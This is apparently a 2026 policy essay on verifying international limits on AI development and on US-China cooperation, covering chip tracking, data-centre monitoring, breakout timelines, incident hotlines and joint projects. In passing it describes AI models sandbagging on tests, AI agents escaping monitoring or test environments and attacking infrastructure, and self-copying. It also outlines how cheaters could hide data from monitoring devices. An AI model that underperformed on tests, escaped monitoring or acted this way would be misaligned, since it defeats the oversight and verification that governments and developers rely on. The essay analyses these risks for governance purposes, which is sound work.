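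Inspectors have to detect a dangerous breach early enough for other countries to respond, but they do not have to catch every breach. George Shultz, Reagan's secretary of state, defended the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles by testifying that there was "no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification" but that the treaty's checks were good enough, according to *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025). A company that secretly trained a small chatbot might break a compute cap without endangering anyone, while a secret attempt at superintelligence might have to be stopped within weeks.

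### What inspectors would have to check

An agreement to limit AI development raises four questions:

- Where are the chips?
- What are they computing?
- What can the resulting models do?
- Are there secret sites?

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that a system of checks is only as strong as its weakest part. Perfect monitoring of declared data centres would achieve little if a country could train a forbidden model at an undeclared one. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals and found that they focused more on monitoring known sites than on finding hidden ones.

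An AI model's abilities are hard to check. Harack and colleagues, for example, list sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, as an open problem. Most proposals therefore focus on chips instead.

| Method | What it can reveal | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Who owns each chip and where it should be | Could start now for new chips |
| Satellite images and power records | Large undeclared data centres | Works now for sites above about 10 megawatts |
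| On-site inspection | Whether chips are present, and whether they are on | Could start quickly if governments agreed |
| Tamper-evident hardware | Which software a chip is running | Partly available, but rivals may not trust it |
| Records checked by recomputation | Whether a data centre did what its owner declared | Small pilots |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | What a project is for, and whether it exists | Available now, but unreliable |

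### Finding the chips

Under a chip registry, inspectors would record each AI chip at the factory and follow it through testing and packaging to a monitored data centre. Few companies would have to cooperate, as only three, for example, make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. China would also have to open the factories that supply Huawei to inspectors.

A cheat could divert chips in transit or use chips that disappeared before the registry began. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could explain much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That figure is a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster, not evidence that one exists. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't establish where it is, and Epoch has traced only 15 percent of the chips to specific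 data centres, although it looked only for large ones.

Satellite images can help identify large data centres because chips produce heat, and the equipment that removes it is visible from above. A data centre with 10,000 Nvidia H100s uses about 10 megawatts and could fit in a building of 2,000 square metres. It would probably have an array of cooling towers, which would look odd on such a small building. One researcher's image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every one below. Smaller sites are harder to identify because a site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

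Electricity records have a similar limit, because cryptocurrency mines and many factories use power steadily day and night, just as data centres do. A state could also put its chips inside a large industrial site or generate its own electricity. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a state actively hides its chips, nobody can rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 of them, though hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

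Several imperfect methods can work well together. If three independent methods each had a 50 percent chance of finding a hidden site, together they would have an 87.5 percent chance of finding it. But the methods may not be independent, because a data centre inside a steelworks would be hard to find from both satellite images and power records.

### Checking what the chips do

At a declared site, inspectors could count the chips, trace the cables, and install cameras and seals. They could confirm that a chip was switched off, but they could not tell by looking at a running chip what it was computing. A complete shutdown is therefore much easier to verify than a limit on what a data centre may do. Koopmanschap and Barten treat switching chips off as the fallback when other checks leave doubt.

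A government could obstruct inspectors by delaying them or keeping them out of certain rooms, so many proposals include surprise inspections. Harack and colleagues think inspectors could start work comparatively quickly but would not be reliable enough to support an agreement on their own.

Tamper-evident hardware could show what a chip is computing. Some leading AI chips already offer confidential computing, which keeps data secret during a computation and lets the chip prove which software it is running. Someone trying to cheat might tamper with the chip to falsify its reports. Each government might also suspect that the other had built a back door into the hardware, and nobody can inspect the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it.

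New monitoring features would take several years to design, manufacture and install across the world's data centres. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that international proposals rely on technical mechanisms, such as meters inside chips, that are not yet good enough.

Some recent designs put the monitoring equipment outside the chips. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* starts with guards, access controls and inspection of the wiring, and does not require any chip that both sides trust. The Cankaya and colleagues design would record a data centre's communications and check them later by recomputation:

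1. A device on every cable to the outside world computes a fingerprint of the data that passes through. The fingerprint, called a hash, identifies the data without revealing it.
2. Inspectors receive only the fingerprints. The data centre's owner gets a copy of everything the inspectors receive, so it can check that no secrets leak.
3. The owner stores the original data.
4. The inspectors later pick fingerprints at random. The owner sends the matching data to a secure facility, which repeats the computation and reports whether the results agree.

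Inspectors need to check only a small sample. If one record in 1,000 is false, 3,200 random checks have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false record, however large the data centre is. If only one in 10,000 is false, the chance falls to 27 percent. A cheater would therefore try to hide as much as possible in very few records.

A cheat could also hide messages in the timing of data packets or in unused parts of their headers, so the device changes both. A cheat could still hide information in the small differences that inspectors have to allow because AI computations do not always give exactly the same result twice. The design would make it hard to get a forbidden model out of the data centre, but would not directly stop anyone from training and using one inside. Recording the traffic between chips would help, but Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*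 describes unsolved problems with splitting the optical signals and making enough of the equipment.

A demonstration device might cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Amodo, a hardware engineering company, is building a recomputation pilot on one rack of Nvidia chips, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. A startup called Lucid Computing is testing similar methods against a government-funded team that tries to defeat them and publishes both failures and successes. These descriptions come from the developers themselves, and a full system would have to cover 100,000 or more chips, far more than the single rack in Amodo's pilot.

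### Asking people

Interviews and whistleblowers can reveal a project's purpose, which may be impossible to work out from its electricity use. An agreement could let inspectors question engineers and could protect anyone who reported a breach. But a government can coach or threaten its staff, and small projects employ fewer people who might talk.

The Soviet biological weapons programme shows both the value and the limits of relying on insiders to expose violations. It had a huge staff, yet Western governments learned its true scale only after Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected to Britain in 1989. One defector was enough to expose the programme, but he came forward 17 years after the Soviet Union signed the treaty it violated. A secret AI project could need far fewer people, especially if AI agents did much of the work.

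### How long would a secret training run take?

How quickly inspectors must find a forbidden training run depends partly on how long the run takes. Suppose each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and the developer gets 40 percent of that in practice. Ten thousand chips then perform 4 × 10¹⁸ useful operations a second. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 290 days, with that many chips and about 29 days with 100,000.

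Better algorithms shorten both times. If the compute needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year, as in the estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, the times to train an equally capable model become:

| | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 290 days | 29 days |
| After one year | 96 days | 10 days |
| After two years | 32 days | 3 days |
| After three years | 11 days | 1 day |

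Suppose inspectors need 90 days to find a secret site with 10,000 chips, and governments need another 60 to agree on a response and stop the project. If training began today, they would stop it about halfway through. If it began a year from now, the developer would finish in 96 days, almost two months before governments could stop it.

These times are rough estimates. Scher and colleagues assume that each chip does about 2.5 times as much useful work, which would cut 290 days to about 116. Newer chips are faster still. But a real project would also need time for experiments, failed runs and later training. Nobody knows whether a model becomes dangerous at 10²⁶ operations.

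Lowering the cap as algorithms improve would also make forbidden runs harder to detect, because smaller runs need fewer chips. At the cap of 10²⁴ operations in MIRI's draft, a developer with 100 chips could complete a forbidden run in 290 days. The resulting model would be weaker than today's best, so it would not be dangerous now. But if algorithms improved threefold each year, after four years the same 100 chips, which fit in a container, could train a model that would take 8 × 10²⁵ operations today. Inspectors are therefore most likely to succeed while dangerous training still needs a large data centre.

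### Military and civilian AI look alike

In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI is in a "dead zone" for arms control because military and civilian AI are hard to tell apart and both are spread throughout the economy and the armed forces. Software that plans a company's deliveries could also plan an army's supplies. To find out which it was doing, inspectors would need access to code and data that might reveal commercial secrets and military weaknesses.

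They therefore think governments should try to make military AI recognisable instead of controlling AI itself. Policy choices have sometimes made weapons easier to recognise. Long-range missiles and space rockets once looked much the same, but by the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union had put their missiles in underground silos and kept launching space rockets above ground. Military AI could similarly run on distinct hardware or carry technical markers. A "cartel" of leading states and companies would set the standards. Companies would join to win government contracts and keep access to important markets.

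This is a strong objection to any rule that permits civilian AI and forbids military AI. It is weaker against a cap on training runs, because the cap would apply to both, so inspectors would not need to know a model's purpose. Harack and colleagues also expect detailed rules for AI weapons to remain hard to verify, but are much more optimistic about rules for data centres. The cartel would do little about loss of control, since a civilian company could still build a superintelligence.

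### Inspection can expose secrets

Even a cap that applied equally to civilian and military AI would require inspectors to visit places that governments want to keep secret. Saddam Hussein obstructed United Nations inspectors in the 1990s partly because he feared that what they learned about his security services would help foreign powers attack him. Inspectors checking compliance with an AI cap might similarly learn the location of data centres that an army depends on, or the methods behind a company's best model.

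Fingerprints and recomputation are meant to solve this problem. Vaynman and Volpe assume that inspectors would probably have to see algorithms and training data. Harack and colleagues propose checking this material in a neutral data centre that both sides had inspected, so that inspectors would learn only whether it complied with the rules. Governments could also keep AI data centres away from military bases. Harack and colleagues suggest keeping military chips in monitored containers that a government could move to undisclosed locations.

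If these methods work, they will remove much of the conflict between transparency and secrecy. But no one has yet tested them against the full resources of a major intelligence agency. A government might also refuse to send its most valuable models to the neutral data centre for fear that it would become the best place in the world to steal secrets.

### Ideas and stolen models

A country could obey the chip limits and still make progress through research. It could repeat one of Epoch AI's tests of automated research on sixteen chips in about eight days, and inspectors would be unlikely to notice such a small experiment. Scher and colleagues would ban dangerous research, but Harack and colleagues consider controls on researchers and algorithms much harder to enforce than controls on hardware.

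The best reply is that a new technique becomes dangerous mainly when someone uses it on a large scale, which still takes many chips. The need for chips gives inspectors another chance to detect a breach, but only if the agreement's limits account for techniques inspectors don't know about.

Theft is harder to deal with because a thief does not need to train a model. Someone who stole a dangerous model could use it at once, which would cut the breakout time in the table to almost nothing. Distillation is slower, but it can also copy abilities with much less compute.

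Someone who stole a model would still need many chips to run thousands of copies, so inspectors should check how data centres use models as well as how they train them. Equipment that records everything leaving a data centre could make theft through the network harder. A limit on dangerous models would also leave less for spies to steal. None of these measures would help much if a thief could cause a disaster with a stolen model and only a few chips.

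### What the nuclear record teaches

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) compares the International Atomic Energy Agency's methods with possible AI equivalents. The basic approach transfers well to AI. The agency's inspectors keep accounts of nuclear material and use cameras and seals to check that nobody has moved it. They aim to detect the diversion of eight kilograms of separated plutonium, roughly enough for a bomb, within about a month. Chips are AI's closest equivalent to plutonium because developers need many of them and they are hard to make.

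The International Atomic Energy Agency learned from Iraq that checking declared sites was not enough. Before the 1991 Gulf War, its inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear material but missed a large secret weapons programme. The agency later gained wider powers to look for undeclared activities in countries that agreed to those powers.

The comparison misleads in other ways. The computing power needed for a given AI capability falls threefold every year, but the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb does not. Inspectors can find tiny particles of enriched uranium on a wall, whereas a computer leaves no such trace of what it calculated last month. Vaynman and Volpe add that a visit to a nuclear power station reveals little about a country's other military forces, while AI could be part of all of them. The agency also mostly inspects countries without nuclear weapons, but an AI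 agreement would have to bind the two strongest powers.

Agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union are a better guide to that. Under the 1987 missile treaty, American inspectors lived outside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia and Soviet inspectors lived outside one in Utah. They checked what came out of the gates without touring the production lines, much as Cankaya's device would check the data leaving a data centre.

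States demand more verification when they could lose more from cheating by others. Governments accepted a ban on biological weapons without inspections partly because they doubted that secret breaches would seriously threaten them. They did not agree to the Chemical Weapons Convention until they had solved the problem of verification, which took decades. Governments that expect AI to decide the balance of power will probably demand at least as much verification as they did for chemical weapons.

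### Could it be ready in time?

In July 2025 Harack and colleagues judged that governments could not yet verify compliance with rules on what data centres compute, but could do so after five years of serious effort and perhaps sooner. They thought equipment outside the chips might take only months to design and deploy if governments made it a priority. A full system would take at least a year, and perhaps a few years. If governments began early in 2027, it might therefore be ready between 2028 and 2032. That would be too late if Miles Brundage is right that AI will do almost all computer work better than people by the end of 2027.

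Governments have not yet made that effort. The AI company employees who asked Washington for help wrote in their July letter that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (Fortune, 2026). IFP, an American think tank, wants the United States to use its AI talks with China to prepare verification measures together.

Some Chinese researchers are also interested in verification. Dong Ting of Tsinghua University writes in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that cryptography can already prove to outsiders that something happened, without revealing a model's weights or data. In November, Chinese and Western researchers published a joint paper on the subject. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) treat human oversight, mathematical proof and infrastructure monitoring as complementary methods, but say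 they vary in maturity and need more testing. These researchers do not speak for their governments.

The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting the size of underground nuclear tests in 1974, but disagreed for years about how to measure the explosions. In 1988 each let the other's scientists measure a test at its own site. The treaty came into force in 1990, 16 years after they signed it. A joint experiment on one American and one Chinese data centre could settle similar technical arguments about AI, but it should start well before either country needs the results.

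If an emergency came before better verification methods were ready, governments could still use cruder ones. They could register new chips, declare their largest data centres, and let inspectors confirm that some of them were switched off. This would be expensive, because customers would lose the use of those chips, and it would not rule out a secret site, but it could stop the largest known projects while engineers built something better. Rivals could also run a project together. Harack and colleagues think rivals could verify such a project even with today's methods, because members of a shared institution can normally see how it uses what they contribute.

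## Working with a rival: from shared safety research to a joint AI project

Governments that cannot yet verify compliance with a limit on AI can still cooperate in other ways. They could warn each other about accidents, share safety research, or even build advanced AI together. Closer cooperation requires more trust, and more limited forms can help rivals learn how much trust is justified.

| Step | What it requires | What it risks |
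|---|---|---|
| Incident hotline | Officials who will answer, and an agreed idea of an incident | A government could pass off an attack as an accident |
| Exchange of safety findings | Rules on what researchers may disclose | The findings may also improve the rival's models |
| Joint testing | Access to each other's models, or a neutral test site | Testers may learn a model's weaknesses |
| Common standards | Shared definitions and tests | The standards may be too vague to matter |
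| Shared research institute | Money, compute and staff from both countries | Spying, and fewer safety researchers at AI companies |
| Single joint project | Shared control of the best models and an end to competing projects | Concentrated power, and members who leave with the knowledge |

### Competing on capabilities, cooperating on safety

If China lost control of a superintelligence, Americans would suffer too. The United States could therefore try to stay ahead in AI while helping China keep its systems under control, and China could do the same.

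Whether joint safety research with a rival is wise depends on what the two sides share. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) consider the risks that such research could advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information, or give a rival an opportunity to do harm. They conclude that verification methods and shared protocols may be the most suitable subjects.

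A better way to check a data centre's records does not make anyone's model more capable. Developing an inspection device together also helps both sides understand it, which they need to do before they will trust it. Protocols might cover what a company should do when an AI agent escapes its monitoring, or who must approve giving an agent access to a power grid.

Tests for dangerous abilities are harder to share. To find out whether a model could help someone make a virus, testers need questions written by people who know how to make one, and the questions themselves may be dangerous. A method for drawing out a model's hidden abilities would also help someone who wanted to use them.

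Scientists are ahead of their governments in cooperating on AI safety. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) have brought together leading Chinese and Western researchers since 2023, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao. In Beijing in March 2024, participants agreed on red lines that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without explicit human approval, helping build weapons of mass destruction, or deceiving its designers. In Venice that September, they called for international emergency plans and for independent research on safety and verification.

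The dialogues show that experts from both countries can agree on which dangers to fear. But the experts had no power to bind anyone, and some of the red lines are already hard to apply. Anthropic's models now lead part of the company's research under human supervision, and it is unclear how closely people must supervise that work for their supervision to count as explicit approval.

### Sharing the locks on nuclear weapons

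The United States faced a similar choice about permissive action links, devices that hinder unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. President Kennedy ordered them for American weapons in Europe in 1962. American officials then let the Soviet Union know about the idea, because a Soviet officer who fired a missile without orders could have started a war that neither government wanted.

In the 1990s Chinese scientists wanted help with similar devices, but Washington refused to share the technology. Jeffrey Ding, in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), attributes the difference partly to the devices' growing complexity. The early ones were fairly simple locks, so the Soviets could learn a lot from a general description. Later ones were built deep into the weapon, so useful help would have required long contact between scientists and might have revealed American designs. American and Chinese weapons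 laboratories did begin exchanges that decade, but these collapsed amid accusations of Chinese spying.

The same distinction applies to AI. An American company could tell a Chinese one that it uses a second model to monitor its agents, and reveal little about either model. Helping the Chinese company find out why its own model deceives people might require access to that model's inner workings. Governments should therefore share general methods early, before useful help requires revealing secrets.

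The nuclear case is an easy one in another respect, since a lock does not make a bomb more powerful.

### When safety research makes AI more useful

Safety research often improves AI. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training AI on people's judgments about its behaviour, partly to make AI safer. OpenAI later used a version of it to make ChatGPT helpful enough that millions of people wanted to use it. A model that reliably follows instructions is safer, but it is also more useful as a product and as a weapon.

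A rival might also use safety research to take more risks. If Chinese developers thought they had solved a control problem, they might build a more powerful system sooner.

The usual reply is that governments can choose what to share. A report on how an agent escaped a test environment helps others fix the same flaw but teaches them little about building a stronger agent. But even research that helps a rival catch up may be worth sharing. Suppose American officials see an 80 percent chance that the United States will build superintelligence first and a 20 percent chance that China will. They put the risk of losing control of it at 10 percent if the United States is first and 30 percent if China is. The total risk of losing control is then 14 percent.

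Now suppose that sharing research would cut China's risk to 20 percent but raise its chance of being first to 25 percent. The total risk would fall to 12.5 percent, and the chance of a safe American win would fall from 72 to 67.5 percent. American officials who assign a value of zero to a safe Chinese win should share the research if disaster is more than three times as bad as a safe American win is good. If sharing raised China's chance of being first to 30 percent, disaster would have to be more than nine times as bad to justify it.

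These numbers are invented, but they suggest that a government that takes loss of control seriously should tolerate some leakage. The argument fails if the rival would ignore the safety advice and use only the parts that improve its models.

### What the two governments signed up to in September

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. In Beijing in May they agreed to build a relationship of "strategic stability". Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared the two governments' accounts and found that they meant different things by the term. The Americans emphasised practical deals, while the Chinese emphasised a doctrine for the relationship.

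Asia Times (2026) reported that the risks of frontier models and the protection of intellectual property would be high on the agenda at the September summit in Washington. Just before it, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York. According to Roytburg, Bessent proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affected national security. China's commerce ministry called this the countries' first dialogue on AI, although Biden administration officials had held talks on AI with China in Geneva in May 2024.

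The official Chinese list of results, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), puts AI seventh, between drug enforcement and the lease of two pandas. It contains two commitments on AI:

- A China-U.S. AI Dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange in November.
- A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents.

The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

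The American fact sheet makes the same two commitments on AI but calls the technology "super intelligence". *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that, according to the fact sheet, both leaders agreed to use that term. The Chinese list uses "AI" throughout.

A more serious problem is that neither text defines what counts as an incident. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) adds that it is unclear what each side would have to tell the other. The White House limited the dialogue's aims from the start. Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

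Sarah Kreps, who favours an open race to AGI, told ABC News that the United States and China both want to avoid a catastrophe, but that the value they place on competing in AI makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together" (*Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026). *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reported no major breakthroughs, although analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

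### Chip controls and the Shenzhen talks

On 16 November, three days before the leaders met again, the Commerce Department tightened its controls on rented chips. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the restrictions on overseas data centres apply only to those that supply "significant volumes of compute", and exempt the recommendation systems used by online shops and social media companies. Under the same text, countries that tolerate evasion could face penalties such as import restrictions.

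The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The timing was awkward because Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen the same day. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that Bessent's department helped write the rule. Bessent was therefore asking China to share warnings while helping to cut off its compute.

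The meeting went ahead anyway. In China's written account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls on both countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. The account does not record an agreement on AI or mention the incident channel or the dialogue that was due to meet that month.

American officials described more than that. BigGo Finance reported that Trump told NBC about the still undefined "minimum guardrails". The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes. He added that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (Faisal, 2026, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*).

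| Commitment | Where it appears | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | Both governments' written lists, September | What the talks should produce |
| Incident channel | Both governments' written lists, September | What counts as an incident, and what to report |
| "Minimum guardrails" | Trump's television interview, November | What the guardrails are |
| Human involvement in military decisions | Bessent's television interview, November | Which actions are "major", and what involvement means |

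Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included the military agreement. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how it would work. Bessent described it loosely, speaking first of "any" military decisions and then only of "major" actions. A drone that picks its own target might violate the first wording but not the second.

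The two countries had earlier reached a narrower but clearer agreement. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts.

The talks of 2026 are some evidence that rivals can compete and cooperate at the same time. The chip rule did not stop Xi from meeting Trump or from asking for more coordination on safety. But nothing they agreed to would have required either side to give up much. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the chip rules and an unfinished tariff deal to test the relationship further.

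### Would anyone answer the hotline?

An incident channel could be very useful in a crisis. Suppose an American company's AI agent escaped during a test and broke into a Chinese power company's network. Chinese officials might think the American government had attacked them. In a quick call, the Americans could explain what had happened and help the Chinese officials stop the agent.

The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar arrangement in 1971, when each promised to notify the other immediately of any accident that might cause an unauthorised nuclear explosion. An AI agreement would need an equally clear rule for when to notify. Each side might have to report any agent that attacks foreign infrastructure without its developer's approval, or any model that copies itself outside its developer's control.

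The call would also have to be believable, because a government that had launched a cyberattack could claim that its AI had acted alone. The caller could support the claim by sharing the agent's activity records, but these might reveal how the model worked.

Previous hotlines between Washington and Beijing have failed because calls went unanswered. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. If Chinese officials treat a phone call as a reward for good relations, the channel may be closed when it is most needed. Using the channel routinely would help, for example to exchange monthly reports of minor incidents.

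### Wider declarations

Other governments and the United Nations also tried to promote cooperation in November. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". According to The Next Web, the signatories set no deadlines or common limits on risk, and neither the United States nor China signed.

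The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries on 23 November to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. A week later Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human control of AI, which would include independent checks and disclosure of incidents. He plans to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to negotiate it. The United States and China belong to the G20, which gives the compact an advantage over the Paris Call, but the US government has already asked the group not to govern AI.

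### Joint tests, common standards and a shared institute

Governments can test a foreign model without cooperating if its developer publishes the weights, as American and British testers did with Kimi K3. They cannot test a closed model this way, and they may not know which safeguards the developer uses or what problems it has already found. Joint testing would fill some of those gaps. The two countries could begin by running the same harmless test on models that are already public and comparing results to see whether they measure safety in the same way.

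American and Chinese engineers already work on common standards through an international committee on AI set up in 2017. Its standards mostly cover terminology and how organisations manage AI. A standard for advanced AI would have to specify, for example, which test results should stop a company from releasing a model, and companies would lobby for tests their own models could pass.

A shared institute would need more money and trust. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart, Trager and colleagues, 2023) describes a possible AI safety project modelled on large scientific collaborations, with enough compute and access to advanced models to do research that universities can't afford. The paper warns that the project could draw safety researchers away from AI companies, and that these companies might not want to give it access to their models.

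The Cold War offers an encouraging precedent for research between rivals. In 1972 the United States, the Soviet Union and ten other countries founded the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis near Vienna, where scientists from both blocs studied shared problems such as energy and pollution. The Reagan administration withdrew American support ten years later, amid concern about Soviet spying, but the institute still exists. Its research avoided military secrets. An AI safety institute could do the same by working on verification and older models, but it would learn less about the systems people fear most.

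### Three models for a joint project

People often call joint development a "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, but they use the phrase for very different things. In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, invoked CERN to promote large European data centres, which would help Europe compete in the AI race rather than replace it.

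*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes the most ambitious joint project. Member states would fund one highly secure project with the exclusive right to develop advanced AI, share its benefits, and ban all such work elsewhere. Companies could still make narrow AI for particular uses. The paper deliberately leaves aside whether governments would agree to this, which is the hardest question about the proposal.

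Forethought's plan for an AI project led by the United States and its allies is modelled on Intelsat, which the United States and other mostly Western countries founded in 1964 to build a global network of communications satellites. Each member received votes and revenue in proportion to its investment in the network.

| | CERN | Early Intelsat | Forethought's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | European states at first | Mostly Western states at first, later more than 100 countries | The United States and eight allies, with shares for others |
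| Voting | One vote per member state | By investment, with about 61 percent for the United States at the start | 52 percent for the United States, with extra conditions for major decisions |
| Security | Open research, with no military work | Ordinary commercial secrecy | Protection against the best foreign spies |
| Benefits | Published knowledge | Satellite services and revenue | Revenue and access to AI |

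CERN is a poor model for building superintelligence, because it publishes its results. Its rules would suit a safety institute much better.

Intelsat is a more useful precedent because it gave the leading country most of the power but not complete control. On important matters, the American member needed the support of partners holding at least 12.5 percent of the votes. A permanent agreement in 1973 limited any one member to 40 percent of the votes. China joined in 1977, but the Soviet Union set up a rival network, Intersputnik. A joint AI project could start among allies and admit a rival later, though the rival might prefer to build its own.

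If China joined as an equal founder, with Washington and Beijing each holding a veto, neither government could use the project against the other, but a dispute over Taiwan could stop all its work, including urgent safety repairs. The members could let a technical director shut a system down without a vote and require both governments' approval to restart it. The system would then stay off until both agreed, which is sensible if the main danger is loss of control but frustrating for members that want the benefits quickly.

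### Why would the leader join?

The United States shared its satellite technology partly because it needed partners. A satellite call from New York to Paris requires a ground station in France. An American company, however, can train and use an AI model at home. The closest equivalent in AI is the chip supply chain, which gives the Netherlands, Taiwan and other allies some bargaining power but gives China much less.

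A country in the lead might still join because it fears disaster. Suppose the United States has an 80 percent chance of winning a race that carries a 15 percent risk of disaster whoever wins. A joint project would give it 60 percent of the benefits and carry a 5 percent risk. If a safe American win is worth 1 and a safe Chinese win is worth 0, joining is better as long as disaster is more than about 1.1 times as bad as winning is good. If the project reduced the risk only to 12 percent, disaster would have to be about five times as bad.

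The case for joining therefore depends mostly on whether the project would be safer. It would not have to rush if nobody else were allowed to compete, and it could employ the best safety researchers from every member country. But a badly managed project might neglect safety while its members argued over jobs and contracts.

Companies would be another obstacle. Their investors have paid for enormous data centres and would demand compensation for losing control of their best models. Governments could license the companies to do some of the project's work, but the companies would then keep much of the knowledge and influence that the project was meant to share.

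Joint projects can also be slow. In 2006, the United States, China, Russia, the European Union, India, Japan and South Korea agreed to build ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France. Each member builds some of the parts and gets access to all the technology. ITER's managers once hoped to start experiments in 2016 and now expect to start in the 2030s. Rivals can tolerate such delays because nobody expects fusion to decide the balance of power within months. For people who want AI to develop slowly, delay might be a reason to support a joint project, as long as members did not lose patience and restart their own projects.

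### Does one project end the race?

A joint project ends the race only if its members stop competing elsewhere. A government could send its second-best researchers to the project and keep its best in a secret laboratory at home, which would also receive all the project's findings. Countries outside the project could keep racing too. A joint project therefore needs much the same inspections as a halt to advanced AI development, at least outside its own data centres.

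MAGIC would also concentrate power, because if it worked as intended, whoever controlled it would control the only advanced AI in the world. An undetected flaw could affect every copy of the system, and no competitor would have a comparable model for checking it or defending people from it. The Baruch Plan would have given an international authority a similar monopoly over dangerous atomic work, but that authority could not have used uranium to run a government, as whoever controlled MAGIC might use advanced AI.

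A multinational project has some protection that a national one lacks. Someone who wanted to give its AI a secret loyalty would have to deceive colleagues from several countries, whose governments would have strong reasons to audit the system. Member countries could also require that several of them approve any major use of the model. These safeguards would protect well against one country seizing the project, but less well against all the member governments agreeing to use AI against their own citizens or non-member countries.

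Security gets harder as more people take part. If each of 3,000 employees had a one in 1,000 chance of leaking secrets in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 95 percent. The project could limit the damage by telling most employees only what they needed to know, but this would also make it easier for the few people who understood the whole system to hide something.

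### When a member leaves with the knowledge

Even close allies have broken up joint projects. British scientists helped the United States build the atomic bomb during the Second World War, but in 1946 Congress ended most of the cooperation. Britain used what its scientists had learned to build its own bomb, which it tested in 1952. A rival that left a joint AI project could probably use what it had learned faster, because it would take software and training methods instead of plans for a factory.

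A joint project can leak technology even if no member leaves. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan worked for a Dutch company that supplied Urenco, a joint British, Dutch and West German project to enrich uranium. He took designs home to Pakistan, which used them in its nuclear weapons programme. When Urenco later built a plant in the United States, it supplied the centrifuges as sealed "black boxes", so the Americans could operate them without learning how to make them.

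An AI project could similarly let members use its models through a monitored connection without receiving the weights. It could also encrypt the weights and divide the key among several members, so that no country could run the model alone. But researchers would still remember the methods, and a country that seized a data centre while the model was running might get the weights anyway.

The chips would then matter most. If the United States left, it could take most of the world's best AI hardware and leave the other members with little. If China left, it would have the knowledge but fewer chips, so it would need time to catch up. China therefore has good reason to insist that some of the data centres be on its territory or in a neutral country, but the United States has equally good reason to refuse, because chips in China would help Beijing race if the project failed.

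Members could reduce the conflict by putting data centres in several countries and making each useless without the others, for example by storing a different part of the model in each. This would slow the work. They could also start with a small project on older chips and add newer chips only after each member had kept its promises for several years. A gradual start would work much better if AGI were a decade away than if it were due in 2028.

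## The ethics of pursuing national supremacy in AI

A government that could share control of advanced AI, or agree with its rivals to limit the technology, needs a moral reason to seek supremacy instead. Supremacy here means a lasting ability to impose its will on every other country. It might be wrong for a democracy to seek such power even if it could achieve it.

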